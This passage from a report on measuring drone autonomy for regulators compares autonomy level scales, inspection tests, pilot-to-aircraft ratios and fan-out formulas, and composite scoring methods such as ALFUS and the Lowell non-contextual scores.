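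*A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* also reports complaints that the SAE levels are ambiguous, that people misuse them, and that they describe products from an engineer's point of view rather than a user's. The technology company Mobileye has proposed using four properties in place of the levels: whether the driver's hands must be on the wheel, whether the driver's eyes must be on the road, whether there is a driver, and whether the car must be able to bring itself to a safe state. In 2023 no alternative was as widely accepted as the SAE scale. But inspectors can check each of Mobileye's properties separately, so if they disagree, they will know which property they disagree about.

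### A scale for aviation

Anderson, Fannin and Nelson adapted the driving levels to aircraft in *Levels of Aviation Autonomy* (2018). According to Wang's *Current Developments and Challenges in Civil Aviation Automation* (2025), they started from a definition of driving as the real-time functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic, and applied it to flying. A pilot's highest priority is to "aviate", which means keeping control of the aircraft and avoiding collisions, so the scale assigns responsibility for path control, obstacle avoidance and fallback.

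| Aviation level | Path control | Obstacle avoidance | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| 1: Assistance | Both | Pilot | Pilot |
| 2: Partial automation | Both | Pilot | Pilot |
| 3: Highly automated | Both | Both | Pilot |
| 4: Fully automated | System | System | System |
| 5: Autonomy | System | System | System |

The scheme has similar levels for a pilot's other work. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, list four further groups of tasks: navigating, communicating, managing the aircraft's systems, and making command decisions. Separate levels are useful for drones because a drone that avoids obstacles perfectly may still need a person to talk to air traffic control.

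The three properties cannot separate all six levels, because levels 1 and 2 have the same entries, and so do levels 4 and 5. To tell each pair apart, an assessor has to decide whether help with flying is "limited", or whether the system works in "most" conditions or all. Assessors could easily disagree about how to apply these words.

There is also a gap between levels 3 and 4, where all three entries change at once. No level fits a drone that controls its path and avoids obstacles by itself but relies on its pilot when something fails, because its entries would be system, system and pilot. Many drones that regulators now have to assess are probably of this kind, which is close to JARUS level 4.

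People also seem to apply the scale inconsistently. For example, Wang puts most current civil aircraft at level 3 or 4, although airliners still rely on their pilots as the fallback, which should rule out level 4. Wang also puts cockpit alerting systems at level 3, but notes that they only display procedures and leave the decision to the crew. That sounds more like assistance, which is level 1.

### Scales for spacecraft

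Controllers on the ground may be out of contact with a satellite for hours, so its designers have to decide in advance what it may do without permission. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, make that permission the main difference between their levels:

- At level 0, the spacecraft can only put itself into a safe mode when it detects a fault.
- At level 1, it also reports on its own condition and surroundings.
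- At level 2, it forecasts risks and suggests responses, but people must start any action.
- At level 3, it deals with faults and risks without asking, and submits plans for the mission for approval.
- At level 4, it carries out its own plans and reports the results, which people check on a regular schedule.
- At level 5, it also sets the parameters of the mission, and people check on it occasionally.

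Permission to act is a useful property for drone regulators to check because the software must either wait for approval when a plan is ready or carry on without it. An inspector can read that setting, or leave a request unanswered and see whether the program proceeds. But someone can change the setting in seconds, so a rating that relies on it should cover every mode the operator can select.

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) extends the scale to groups of satellites and gives ground stations a separate scale. The separation matters for drones too. Planning software on the ground might send a simple drone instructions for every turn, with no human help needed. The whole system would then rate high even though the aircraft alone would rate low. An autonomy rating should measure dependence on people, so the assessor should rate the whole system, then find out separately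 what the aircraft does if it loses contact with the ground software.

The spacecraft levels have a more limited purpose than a legal classification. Baker and Phillips want them to provide a common language for talking to lawmakers, officials and the public, and leave the complexity of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its tasks for later work. A satellite that plans routine photographs might therefore reach the same level as one that must manoeuvre through a crowded orbit. JARUS avoids some of this problem by tying a level to an operational design domain.

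A level also doesn't show whether a system is ready for its role. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish autonomy levels, which assign roles to people and machines, from readiness levels, which describe how mature the technology is. A company could design a drone for JARUS level 4 but have only a prototype that misses half of the faults it should report. Level 4 would correctly describe the design, but approving the drone on that basis would be a serious mistake.

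### What an inspector can read and test

Evaluators can find evidence of most role-based properties in documents, settings and the layout of the control station. A few short tests can then show whether the equipment matches the description.

| Property | What to read | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to intervene | Controls, link coverage, commands the drone may refuse | Order a turn where reception is worst, and time the response |
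| Task assignment | Flight manual, software modes and their default settings | Start each mode and see what the drone does without input |
| Monitoring | Staffing rules, pilots' other duties, alert settings | Create a harmless fault without warning the pilot, and see who or what notices |
| Permission to act | The default when the pilot does not answer | Leave a request unanswered |
| Fallback | Emergency procedures and lost-link settings | Cut the link in flight, then repeat with the usual landing site blocked |
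| Operational design domain | Limits on wind, light and place | Request a flight outside the limits and see whether the software refuses |

The lost-link test is the most informative about fallback. If the drone circles until the link returns, it still depends on its pilot to finish the flight. If it lands at a prepared site, it is its own fallback, at least in that situation. If it lands wherever it is, the assessor has to consider what might be underneath. None of these responses changes the legal class of the flight under the British and European guidance, so an inspector who records only the class will miss how the drone handles a lost link.

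These tests might take a few days, while measuring a rare intervention takes thousands of flight hours. The shorter testing gives weaker evidence of reliability. Twenty successful lost-link tests in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the procedure fails less than about 14% of the time. But the tests do show that the procedure exists and that the manual describes it correctly, which is most of what is needed for a role-based rating.

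### When crews do not follow the described role

An operator can pass all of these tests and still run its flights differently. Suppose a company tells the regulator that its pilots watch each flight continuously, as JARUS level 3 requires, but on quiet afternoons the pilots book maintenance, answer customers and wait for an alarm. They are then working at level 4, and nobody has checked whether the alarms catch everything an attentive pilot would have seen.

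Drones can also get more help than described in the manual. Another company describes its drones as level 4, but its pilots don't trust the alarms and watch every landing. If the company later cuts its staff to the number a level 4 role allows, that help will disappear, and nobody will know how much the drones had depended on it.

Research on trust in automation gives some reason to expect both problems. Hobbs and colleagues report that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error. People with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. Frequent false alarms have led pilots to switch off critical alerting systems, and a level 4 role would be impossible without alerts.

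If higher levels bring stricter software reviews, an applicant has a reason to claim that its pilots watch constantly, but if they allow fewer pilots, it has a reason to claim that nobody needs to watch. A regulator could reduce the temptation to misstate the pilots' role by attaching requirements to each claim. A company that claims constant monitoring should have to keep enough staff on duty and give them no other work, and one that claims nobody needs to watch should have to test its alarms.

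The order of events in the log can show which role the pilots are following, but the intervention time share can't, because watching a screen isn't logged as an intervention. At level 4, most interventions should come after an alert. If an operator records 60 takeovers and 45 of them came without an alert, the pilots must have been watching at least some of the time, regardless of the role described in the manual. Sixty records are enough to show this, although they may be far too few to compare intervention rates between operators.

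Takeovers without an alert are much less useful for finding pilots who should be watching but aren't. If the drone is good, the log may be empty whether the pilot is careful or absent. To tell the difference, the inspector would have to visit unannounced, or create a harmless fault, such as a small drift from the planned route, and time the pilot's response.

### The dispute over levels

Some specialists think that regulators and engineers should stop using levels. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department abandon its debate over how to define them. The board argued that levels direct attention to the computer, when the harder problem is how the computer and its operator work together. It also pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once, because people delegate some functions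 and keep others. It proposed examining instead which decisions people delegate, how this changes during a mission, and what trade-offs the design involves.

Rating each function separately, as JARUS does, addresses the point that a system can be at several levels at once, but it does less to address teamwork. Suppose two drones both avoid obstacles at level 3. One shows its pilot the obstacle it has detected and the turn it is about to make, while the other turns without showing either. The second drone's pilot is more likely to take over unnecessarily, or to trust the drone when it has missed something. Although both drones have the same level, this difference could matter more to safety than a difference of one level.

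EASA's levels for artificial intelligence include teamwork. The 2024 paper for *Aviation Autonomy* lists separate levels for a human and an AI system that cooperate and for a pair that collaborate. Higher levels separate decisions that the human can override from those that nobody can. But calling an arrangement "collaboration" doesn't establish that the two exchange the right information in time, so someone still has to watch pilots use the system.

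Levels can also omit people other than the pilot. Idris (2020), writing for NASA, treats independence from human air traffic services on the ground as a key to handling more aircraft. A drone with no pilot might still need a controller to keep it away from other traffic. It could be rated at the top of a scale based only on the pilot's role, even if the controller had more work than before.

The number of competing scales is a practical nuisance. One footnote in an FAA safety framework for aircraft automation refers to schemes from JARUS, EASA, SAE and a manufacturers' association. In *Coming to Terms*, Newman (2020) calls "levels of autonomy" unsound and notes that aviation has several such scales but still no agreed definition of "autonomy".

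The usual reply is that the law needs clear thresholds. If an aircraft performs 40% of its functions alone, a court cannot give somebody 60% of a pilot's duties. The 2024 paper for *Aviation Autonomy* explains that a clear line between piloted and autonomous flight helps determine which rules apply to airworthiness, operations, right of way in the air and accident investigation. It adds that a pilot is legally responsible for the "operation and safety of the aircraft", which is broader than any list of functions.

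That is a good argument for a threshold, but not for a six-step scale. The Law Commission used it to argue against writing the JARUS levels directly into legislation, while praising them as a very clear description of what each function does. The Defense Science Board was advising people who design and buy systems and can study them in detail. Its advice is compatible with the Commission's, because designers can do without levels even if legislators set a threshold.

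A step in an autonomy scale is worth putting into a rule only if it changes someone's duties. Three of the boundaries in the JARUS scale could meet that condition. When the machine starts to carry out a function, the regulator needs evidence about its software. When the pilot no longer has to watch, the regulator has to examine the alarms and the staffing. When nobody can intervene, responsibility moves towards the operator. The difference between reading the airspeed from a display and having the machine hold it matters for training and design, but it hardly needs its own legal class. A regulator could describe the three boundaries in plain words in its rules and leave out the level numbers.

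## How many aircraft one pilot supervises

A pilot who no longer has to watch one drone continuously can supervise others too, perhaps 20 in all. The pilot-to-aircraft ratio, written 1:20 in that case, therefore gives a regulator some idea of how much help each aircraft needs, and it is far easier to establish than an intervention rate. An inspector can read the planned ratio in the operator's manual before the first flight and check it later against a roster or control-room log. The FAA's proposed flight records would include each flight's time, duration and assigned staff, so an inspector could count how many overlapping flights were assigned to each person.

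Two inspectors could still get different answers from the same log if one used the average number of drones and the other used the peak. Suppose a pilot supervises one drone for seven hours and 20 drones for one hour. The average over the shift is about 3.4 drones, but the peak is 20, and 20 of the 27 flight hours came during the peak hour. A regulator worried about overload needs the peak, counting only drones in the air. The log also has to show when one pilot hands a drone to another, so recording one name per flight is not enough.

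### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

In the early 2000s, researchers on human-robot interaction began to estimate how many machines one person could run. Olsen and Goodrich give the basic formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect tolerance, meaning how well it keeps working while its user ignores it. To quantify this, they set a minimum acceptable level of performance. The neglect time is how long the robot stays above that level without attention, and the interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

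Suppose a drone can fly for 38 minutes before it meets something it cannot handle, and its pilot needs two minutes to deal with the problem. In each 40-minute cycle, the drone takes up 5% of the pilot's time. Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot attention demand. Its reciprocal is the fan-out, an estimate of how many such machines one person can run at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

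Here the fan-out is 38 ÷ 2 + 1, or 20. While the first drone flies unattended for 38 minutes, the pilot can help 19 others for two minutes each. The "+ 1" counts the first drone.

*Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood, uses a slightly different version, dividing the time a robot works after each command by the interaction time. The two versions give the same result if the robot keeps working while somebody attends to it. If the drone hovers while its pilot plans a new route, those two minutes don't count as work, and the fan-out is 19.

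Neglect time is hard to measure without a real user. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by placing simulated robots at random and leaving them alone until they got stuck. This consistently gave longer times than they saw in practice, because users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and often didn't trust robots to get round small obstacles. A manufacturer's figure for unattended flight could easily be too high for the same reasons.

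Robot attention demand is almost the same quantity as the intervention time share, so the fan-out is roughly one divided by that share. The two invented fleets had shares of 0.1% and 0.5%, so by this formula one pilot could run 1,000 of Fleet A's drones or 200 of Fleet B's. Neither would be sensible in practice, partly because a log of commands misses most of the interaction time. Olsen and Wood think interaction time also includes checking which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, and working out a solution.

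If the pilot routinely checks each drone for ten seconds every ten minutes, the checks take 1.7% of the pilot's time per drone, and the fan-out falls to 56 for Fleet A and 46 for Fleet B. Fleet B's drones need five times as much intervention time as Fleet A's, yet its fan-out is less than a fifth lower. Fan-out is therefore a poor way to distinguish two fleets that both need little help.

### Adding the time aircraft spend waiting

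The basic formula assumes that the pilot starts helping the moment a drone needs help. A correction comes from Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, who add the time a drone spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because its pilot is busy with another, or because the pilot hasn't noticed the problem. If the drones in the example wait two minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 20 to 10.5 (38 ÷ 4 + 1).

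To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Nine had piloting experience, but none had flown drones operationally. Three people used each of four versions of the control software, and everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and one with 13. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, much more than queues did.

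Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds. Another version flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and they could not control even four effectively. Extra automation may therefore not raise the ratio if it distracts the pilot.

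Three people per version are too few to make the percentages precise. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, with good reason. Waiting times tend to grow with the fleet, so a prediction based on delays among four drones will probably be too optimistic for 20.

### Experiments on larger fleets

Olsen and Wood tested larger numbers, though with ground robots. People in groups of eight, each with 18 robots available, raced to find targets in simulated mazes. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots a person kept moving. Three kinds of robot had the same controls but dealt with obstacles differently.

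| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles | Fan-out, many obstacles and a smaller screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

People kept more robots moving when the robots could handle more on their own, which is good evidence that the ratio can track independence. But for the most capable robots, clearing some of the obstacles made almost as much difference as upgrading from bouncing off obstacles to planning a path. The smaller screen forced people to scroll, so they kept about a fifth fewer robots moving. A ratio therefore means little unless the regulator also knows where the aircraft fly and what the control station is like.

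Motivation also mattered. In earlier trials without prizes, some students collected their pay without trying hard, and videos showed that they could have managed more robots. The simulated robots also couldn't crash, so nobody had to be as careful as the pilot of a real drone.

Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending on the automation. That range is too wide to support a single limit. ASSURE (2021), a university alliance that researches drones for the FAA, ran extensive experiments on one person supervising several aircraft. These experiments used computer models of the tasks to identify which factors later trials with people should examine.

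The NASA-led paper by Sakakeeny and colleagues is a concept study with no participants, but it explains why two pilots who each supervise four aircraft (1:4) can have very different jobs. In its example, one pilot is responsible for four cargo aircraft. One has just taken off, another is approaching busy airspace, a third is taxiing at a different airport, and the fourth is joining the traffic around a small airfield with no control tower. The pilot may have to monitor four kinds of communication link, talk to three air traffic controllers, and listen for other pilots near the small airfield. Supervising four drones cruising over farmland would be far less work.

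The paper also gives a reason to expect that higher ratios will require more automation. A pilot with one aircraft can act on a controller's instructions in time to resolve a distant conflict with other traffic. A pilot with many aircraft may respond too slowly, so Sakakeeny and colleagues would have that pilot keep the aircraft apart with help from software. As the conflict gets closer, the software on the ground would take over, and then the aircraft itself.

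### When two aircraft need help at once

An average can make a pilot's job look easier than it is. Suppose one pilot supervises 20 drones, and each needs help 0.5% of the time, as Fleet B's did. Leaving out routine checks, the pilot is busy only 10% of the time. If the drones need help independently of one another, the chances at any moment are:

P(no drone needs help) = 0.995^20 ≈ 90.46%

P(exactly one does) = 20 × 0.005 × 0.995^19 ≈ 9.09%

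P(two or more do) ≈ 100% − 90.46% − 9.09% = 0.45%

That is about 27 minutes in every 100 hours. If each intervention lasts two minutes, the fleet needs about 300 interventions per 100 hours. Roughly 27 of the requests will come while the pilot is busy, and each of the drones involved will wait about a minute. If interventions last half an hour, as Fleet B's did, there will be only 20, and about two drones will wait about 15 minutes each. Either wait may be acceptable for a drone that can hover safely, but both are too long for one that is ten seconds from hitting a helicopter. An operator with a high ratio of drones to pilots therefore cannot rely on the pilot to prevent that kind of collision.

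The overlaps increase much faster than the fleet:

| Drones per pilot | Pilot's average workload | Time when two or more need help, per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 10% | 27 minutes |
| 40 | 20% | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 100 | 50% | 9 hours |
| 200 | 100% | 26 hours |

The basic fan-out formula would allow every row, including the last. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping pilots within that threshold would limit this fleet to 140 drones per pilot, even before the operator considered queues.

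Operators can reduce the waiting by letting pilots share a fleet. If two pilots have 20 drones each, at least one drone will be waiting for a total of about 54 minutes in every 100 hours. If they share all 40, a drone has to wait only when three or more need help at once, which happens for about six minutes. The ratio is 1:20 either way, so an inspector should record how the pilots divide the work. However, a pilot sharing a fleet may need time to understand a drone that somebody else was watching.

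All these figures assume that each drone needs help independently of the others, but a storm can make many need it at once. Suppose each drone still needs help 0.5% of the time overall, but storms occupy two of every 100 hours. Each drone needs help 20% of the time during a storm and about 0.1% of the time otherwise. In every 100 hours, two or more drones will then need the pilot at once for 1 hour 53 minutes instead of 27 minutes, nearly all of it during the storms. On average, four of the 20 will need help at any moment in a storm. If the pilot takes two minutes over each, the fourth drone will wait six minutes, and others will probably have joined the queue by then. A colleague whose drones are in the same storm won't be able to help much.

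A network fault could be worse, because it might cut the links to all 20 drones at once. The pilot could then help none of them, and each drone would have to avoid other traffic and the other disconnected drones on its own. The San Francisco power cut that stopped many of Waymo's cars showed that one fault can affect a whole fleet. A regulator can test for this in a simulator by making several drones fail together and timing how long the last one waits for help.

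### The ratios that regulators allow

American rules for small drones still require a waiver for one pilot to control several aircraft, according to Stack's FAA presentation, *UAV/UAS Commercial Operations and Authorizations* (2026). According to AIN's *Drone industry faces talent crunch* (2026), an operator with a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight might manage a handful of simultaneous flights today, and 100 or 200 aircraft under Part 108. The larger numbers are for a whole operation, not for one supervisor.

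The FAA's proposal sets no numerical ratio. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a summary of the proposed rule, explains that operators could not assign a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Some permits would also limit the number of aircraft per operator, in certain cases to 100, but not the number per coordinator. Like the Law Commission, the FAA would leave that number to case-by-case decisions.

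Leaving out a number is sensible because the surroundings and the control station affect how many aircraft one person can manage. A limit of 1:10 might be unsafe near a busy airport and unnecessarily strict over farmland. But the FAA's wording leaves officials to decide what "safely" means for each operator. They could ask the operator to state how long a drone can wait for each kind of help. Pilots of average skill would then have to show in a simulator that they can meet those limits when, for example, a quarter of the fleet needs help at once. The trial might take a week or two.

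### What a ratio says about autonomy

A high ratio of aircraft to pilots can set a limit on how much each aircraft depends on its pilot. If one pilot gives 20 drones all the help they need, one drone at a time, each drone takes up at most 5% of the pilot's time on average, which is just below NIST's lowest numbered band for human interaction. This limit doesn't hold if one command can serve many aircraft, as in a drone light show, where a single order to land could apply to hundreds of drones.

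A low ratio is much weaker evidence. An American operator may fly at 1:1 because it has no waiver or because its insurer is cautious. Another may have only one pilot and six drones, so its ratio can't exceed 1:6 however good the drones are. Some operators may also keep spare capacity on purpose. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in which several people share control of a group of robots, suggest that people may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

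Wages also affect how many drones an operator assigns to each pilot. If a pilot costs $40 an hour, going from one drone to ten reduces the cost of supervision from $40 to $4 per flight hour. Going from ten to 20 saves only another $2, or 40 cents if a pilot costs $8 an hour. An operator might reasonably stop at ten at either wage, even if one pilot could safely supervise 20, because the saving may not cover the cost of a new control room or a longer approval process.

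An operator can also improve its ratio without reducing the human help its drones receive. Suppose one pilot supervises 40 drones while three "mission assistants" choose landing sites and answer the software's questions. The ratio on the roster is 1:40, but four people are helping, so the real ratio is 1:10. Robotaxi companies' remote assistants raise the same problem. A regulator should count everyone who can change what a drone does in flight, whatever their job title.

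AIN reports that operators particularly want technicians with a remote pilot certificate, because they can fly a drone to check it after maintenance without taking a pilot away from the operating team. Although a fleet of 200 drones will need many technicians, the count should include the hours they spend piloting these flights but not the hours they spend on repairs, because its purpose is to measure help in flight.

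Flying more slowly can also raise the ratio. In another of Olsen and Wood's tests, people kept an average of 1.62 bouncing robots moving when the robots ran at top speed and 4.44 when they ran at a fifth of that speed. The slower robots were no more intelligent, but they took longer to reach the next obstacle, so their users could ignore them for longer. A delivery company might raise its ratio the same way by slowing its drones, although each parcel would take longer to arrive and might need just as much human help.

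The most dangerous way to raise the ratio of drones to pilots is to give pilots more drones than they can handle. The higher ratio would look impressive, and most days might pass without a problem. To detect the overload, a regulator needs a record of when each drone signaled for help and when someone responded, and occasional tests for problems that neither the drone nor the pilot has detected.

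That record is also useful after a software update. If an update doubled how often each drone needed help, the roster would still list 1:20, but two or more drones would need the pilot at once for about 1 hour 41 minutes in every 100 hours, up from 27 minutes. The longer waits would appear in the log.

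## Combining several properties in one score

ALFUS rates independence from people, mission complexity and environmental complexity on three separate axes. NIST uses the example of a washing machine to explain why independence alone is not enough. A washing machine needs no help during a cycle, so its intervention rate is zero, and one person could supervise a whole launderette. It therefore scores better than almost any drone on the measures discussed so far, but few people would call it highly autonomous.

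The example is a good reason to be wary of comparing machines that do different work. But a regulator can find out how hard a drone's work is without including that difficulty in the drone's score.

### How ALFUS builds a score

Mission complexity covers such things as the number of subtasks, the precision they require, and how much the machine has to cooperate with others or change its plan on the way. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, light, obstacles and radio interference. Human independence, the third axis, contains the intervention measures described earlier. An assessor then works through four steps:

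1. Choose the metrics that matter for the mission and give each a weight.
2. Split the mission into tasks and subtasks until they are small enough to score.
3. Score every subtask on every metric, for example from 0 to 10.
4. Average each subtask's scores using the weights, then average the subtasks to score the task above them, and continue up to the whole mission.

This gives a score for each axis. Averaging the three axes would give one number for the system.

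NIST demonstrates the arithmetic on a military reconnaissance mission. One subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

NIST's example formula divides the weighted total by the number of metrics. An ordinary weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, which is 2.2, and gives 7.1. With NIST's formula, two perfect scores of 10 would average 11. NIST meant the example only to illustrate a software tool, and it asks elsewhere whether the weights should add up to a fixed total. Until someone answers that question, two assessors could report different scores from the same evidence.

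### What NIST left unsettled

The axes overlap, so an assessor could easily count the same difficulty twice. If a drone has to inspect a mast in a strong wind, the wind makes the environment harder, but it also makes the mission more complex because the drone must fly more precisely. Participants in NIST's workshops considered merging the two axes but kept them apart. They also couldn't agree on whether a mission is equally complex when a person does it, since people and machines may split the same job into different subtasks.

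The weights are provisional too. Until it has better guidance, NIST allows a metric a weight of only 0 or 1 and gives every task a weight of 1, so landing safely counts as much as switching on a camera.

Averaging scores is doubtful in some cases. NIST points out that a machine with poor perception probably can't carry out complex tactics, even if it scores well on tactics, so the lower of the two scores would be a better guide than their average.

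Many of the scales are also unfinished. One proposal for measuring the environment divides the number of moves a machine could choose by the number that would serve the mission. In an open field every heading works, so the ratio is 1. If only one heading in 20 is clear, the ratio is 20. But NIST notes that a railway and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, though they differ in difficulty. Difficulty also depends on the machine, because a large ground vehicle may cross a ditch that stops a small one but be too wide for a bridge.

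Even with all this settled, rating a whole system from its missions could take an enormous amount of work. NIST says it might require breaking down every mission in every environment where the system operates.

NIST itself calls a single index for all three axes "over-simplified". In one of its trial schemes, for example, each axis gets a score from 0 to 3 and the level is their sum, so a drone that depends completely on its pilot can score higher than one that needs no help. A drone that a pilot steers by remote control through a very complex mission in very difficult surroundings gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. A drone that does the simplest task in the simplest surroundings without help gets 0 + 0 + 3 = 3.

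### Rating the components before use

ALFUS requires trials of whole missions. Durst, Gray and Trentini wanted to avoid these, so in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011) they proposed rating an unmanned ground vehicle from tests of its components, without reference to any mission or environment. They called the result the vehicle's non-contextual autonomy potential. They extended the method to unmanned systems in general in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (2013).

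The rating has two parts. One is a component performance score. The other is an autonomy level from 0 to 3, which depends on how far the machine gets through a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Senses its surroundings but builds no model of them |
| 1 | Builds a model, for example by recognising an object |
| 2 | Plans, but a person chooses which plan to follow |
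| 3 | Chooses and carries out its own plan without help |

roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels* explains that a machine which fails its mission without human help keeps the same level as one that succeeds. That is right for a rating of dependence on people, and a regulator could have the level before the first commercial flight. The component score is harder to justify, because a longer battery life doesn't reduce the help a drone needs.

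### Seven aircraft and ten features

In *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021) at the University of Massachusetts Lowell carried out the method's fullest test on drones. They rated seven small aircraft on ten features: flight time, charging time, video resolution, field of view, range, thermal camera resolution, weight, top speed, number of sensors, and number of "smart" preprogrammed behaviours.

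These features have different units, so Hertel and colleagues had to make them comparable. Four of their five methods rescale each feature and then add the results. They divide by the highest value, divide by the total, map the values onto a range from 0 to 1, or use z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. The fifth method, the weighted product, raises each feature to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

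weighted sum = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

weighted product = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × …

Features for which lower values are better, such as charging time, get a negative weight. Hertel and colleagues tried equal weights, then their own weights, including 30% for smart behaviours and 15% for sensors. They hid the aircraft's names, but *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the equal-weight scores with the names. The sums below divide each feature by its highest value.

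| Aircraft | Autonomy level | Rank by sum, equal weights | Rank by product, equal weights | Rank by sum, researchers' weights | Rank by product, researchers' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skydio X2D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teal Golden Eagle | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vantage Vesper | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Parrot ANAFI | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Lumenier Nighthawk | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Cleo Dronut | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
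| Flyability Elios 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The Skydio came first every time. The order of the rest depended more on the weights than on which of these two formulas was used. The Elios 2 rose from last to fourth when smart behaviours were given more weight, because it had seven of them.

The published z-scores probably contain a mistake that makes the formula seem to matter much more. With equal weights, they put the Elios 2 second, although it was the heaviest of the seven and had the shortest flight time and range. The z-scores for any feature add up to zero across the group, so the equally weighted totals should too, but the published totals add up to −0.09, which is more than rounding can explain. Recalculating the totals from the published features puts the Elios 2 last again.

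That recalculation requires some guesswork, because the paper includes no rule for filling the blank cells of three aircraft or for turning labels such as "4k" into numbers. All seven equal-weight products match the paper's to two decimal places if one ranks the video labels from 1 to 5 and the thermal cameras from 1 to 4, and fills each blank with the worst value in the group. Filling blanks this way is cautious, but it affects the result. The Vesper, for example, is assigned a charging time of 120 minutes. If it actually charges in an hour, it should have been second instead of third.

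The larger problem is that the score can conflict with the method's own autonomy scale. Norton and colleagues named the four aircraft with the highest weighted products best in class for non-contextual autonomy. Two of them, the Golden Eagle and the Vesper, are at level 0, the bottom of the scale. The Dronut is at level 3 but was not among the four.

The original method added the level to the component score. Hertel and colleagues instead plotted the two as coordinates and measured each aircraft's distance from the Skydio. With the weighted product and their own weights, the Dronut was furthest away, even though it has the same level as the Skydio. The component scores ran from about 3 to 8.5, so they affected the distances more than the levels did. Changing a feature's units also changes these distances, although it doesn't affect a ranking by weighted product alone. Giving the aircraft's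 range in kilometres instead of metres would shrink every component score by 29% and move the Dronut from last place to fourth.

### When the formula reverses the order

Two invented drones show how a sum and a product can disagree. Both properties have a scale from 0 to 10 and equal weights.

| | Drone X (invented) | Drone Y (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence in routine flight | 9 | 5 |
| Independence in handling faults | 2 | 5 |
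| Weighted sum | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Weighted product | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Drone X has the higher overall score if the property scores are added, and Drone Y does if they are multiplied. Adding lets excellent routine flying make up for poor handling of faults, point for point, while multiplying penalises uneven scores. Whether routine flying should make up for poor fault handling is a question of safety policy that can't be settled by arithmetic.

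Rescaling can reverse the order too. Suppose the regulator divides each score by the best in the group and then takes the average. Drone X gets 0.70 and Drone Y gets 0.78. Then a third manufacturer applies with a drone that scores 3 for routine flight and 10 for faults. The best score for faults is now 10 instead of 5, so Drone X falls to 0.60 and Drone Y to 0.53, which puts Drone X ahead even though neither drone has changed. Manufacturers would have good reason to object to such a rule. The regulator can avoid this problem by fixing the scale in advance or by using the weighted product.

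### Scores from flight tests

The Lowell researchers also scored the same aircraft on how they flew. In *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments*, Donald, Gavriel and colleagues (2023) built on ALFUS because they found its theory strong but its application to real systems unclear. They flew indoor tests such as passing through doorways, landing on slopes and inspecting a room. They then turned the results into scores from 0 to 1 using fuzzy logic, which treats a value as partly "low" and partly "medium" instead of forcing it into one class.

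Their method can include all three ALFUS axes, but they lacked data on human independence, so they set that axis to full remote control for every aircraft in every test. The scores therefore don't show which drone needs more help. They show how well each aircraft did with a pilot flying it, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't measure autonomy in the sense that matters here. The Skydio ranked first in the component ranking but last on these scores.

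The overall score is a weighted product of the test scores, and it skips any test an aircraft missed. The Golden Eagle got the highest score, 0.95, from takeoff and landing alone. Norton and colleagues sensibly required at least three tests before naming an aircraft best in class, but that doesn't fully solve the problem:

| Test | Elios 2 | Vesper |
|---|---|---|
| Corridors | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Doorways and windows | 1.00 | 1.00 |
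| Takeoff | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Landing | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Room inspection | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Endurance | 0.50 | no score |
| Weighted product | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Plain average | 0.88 | 0.87 |

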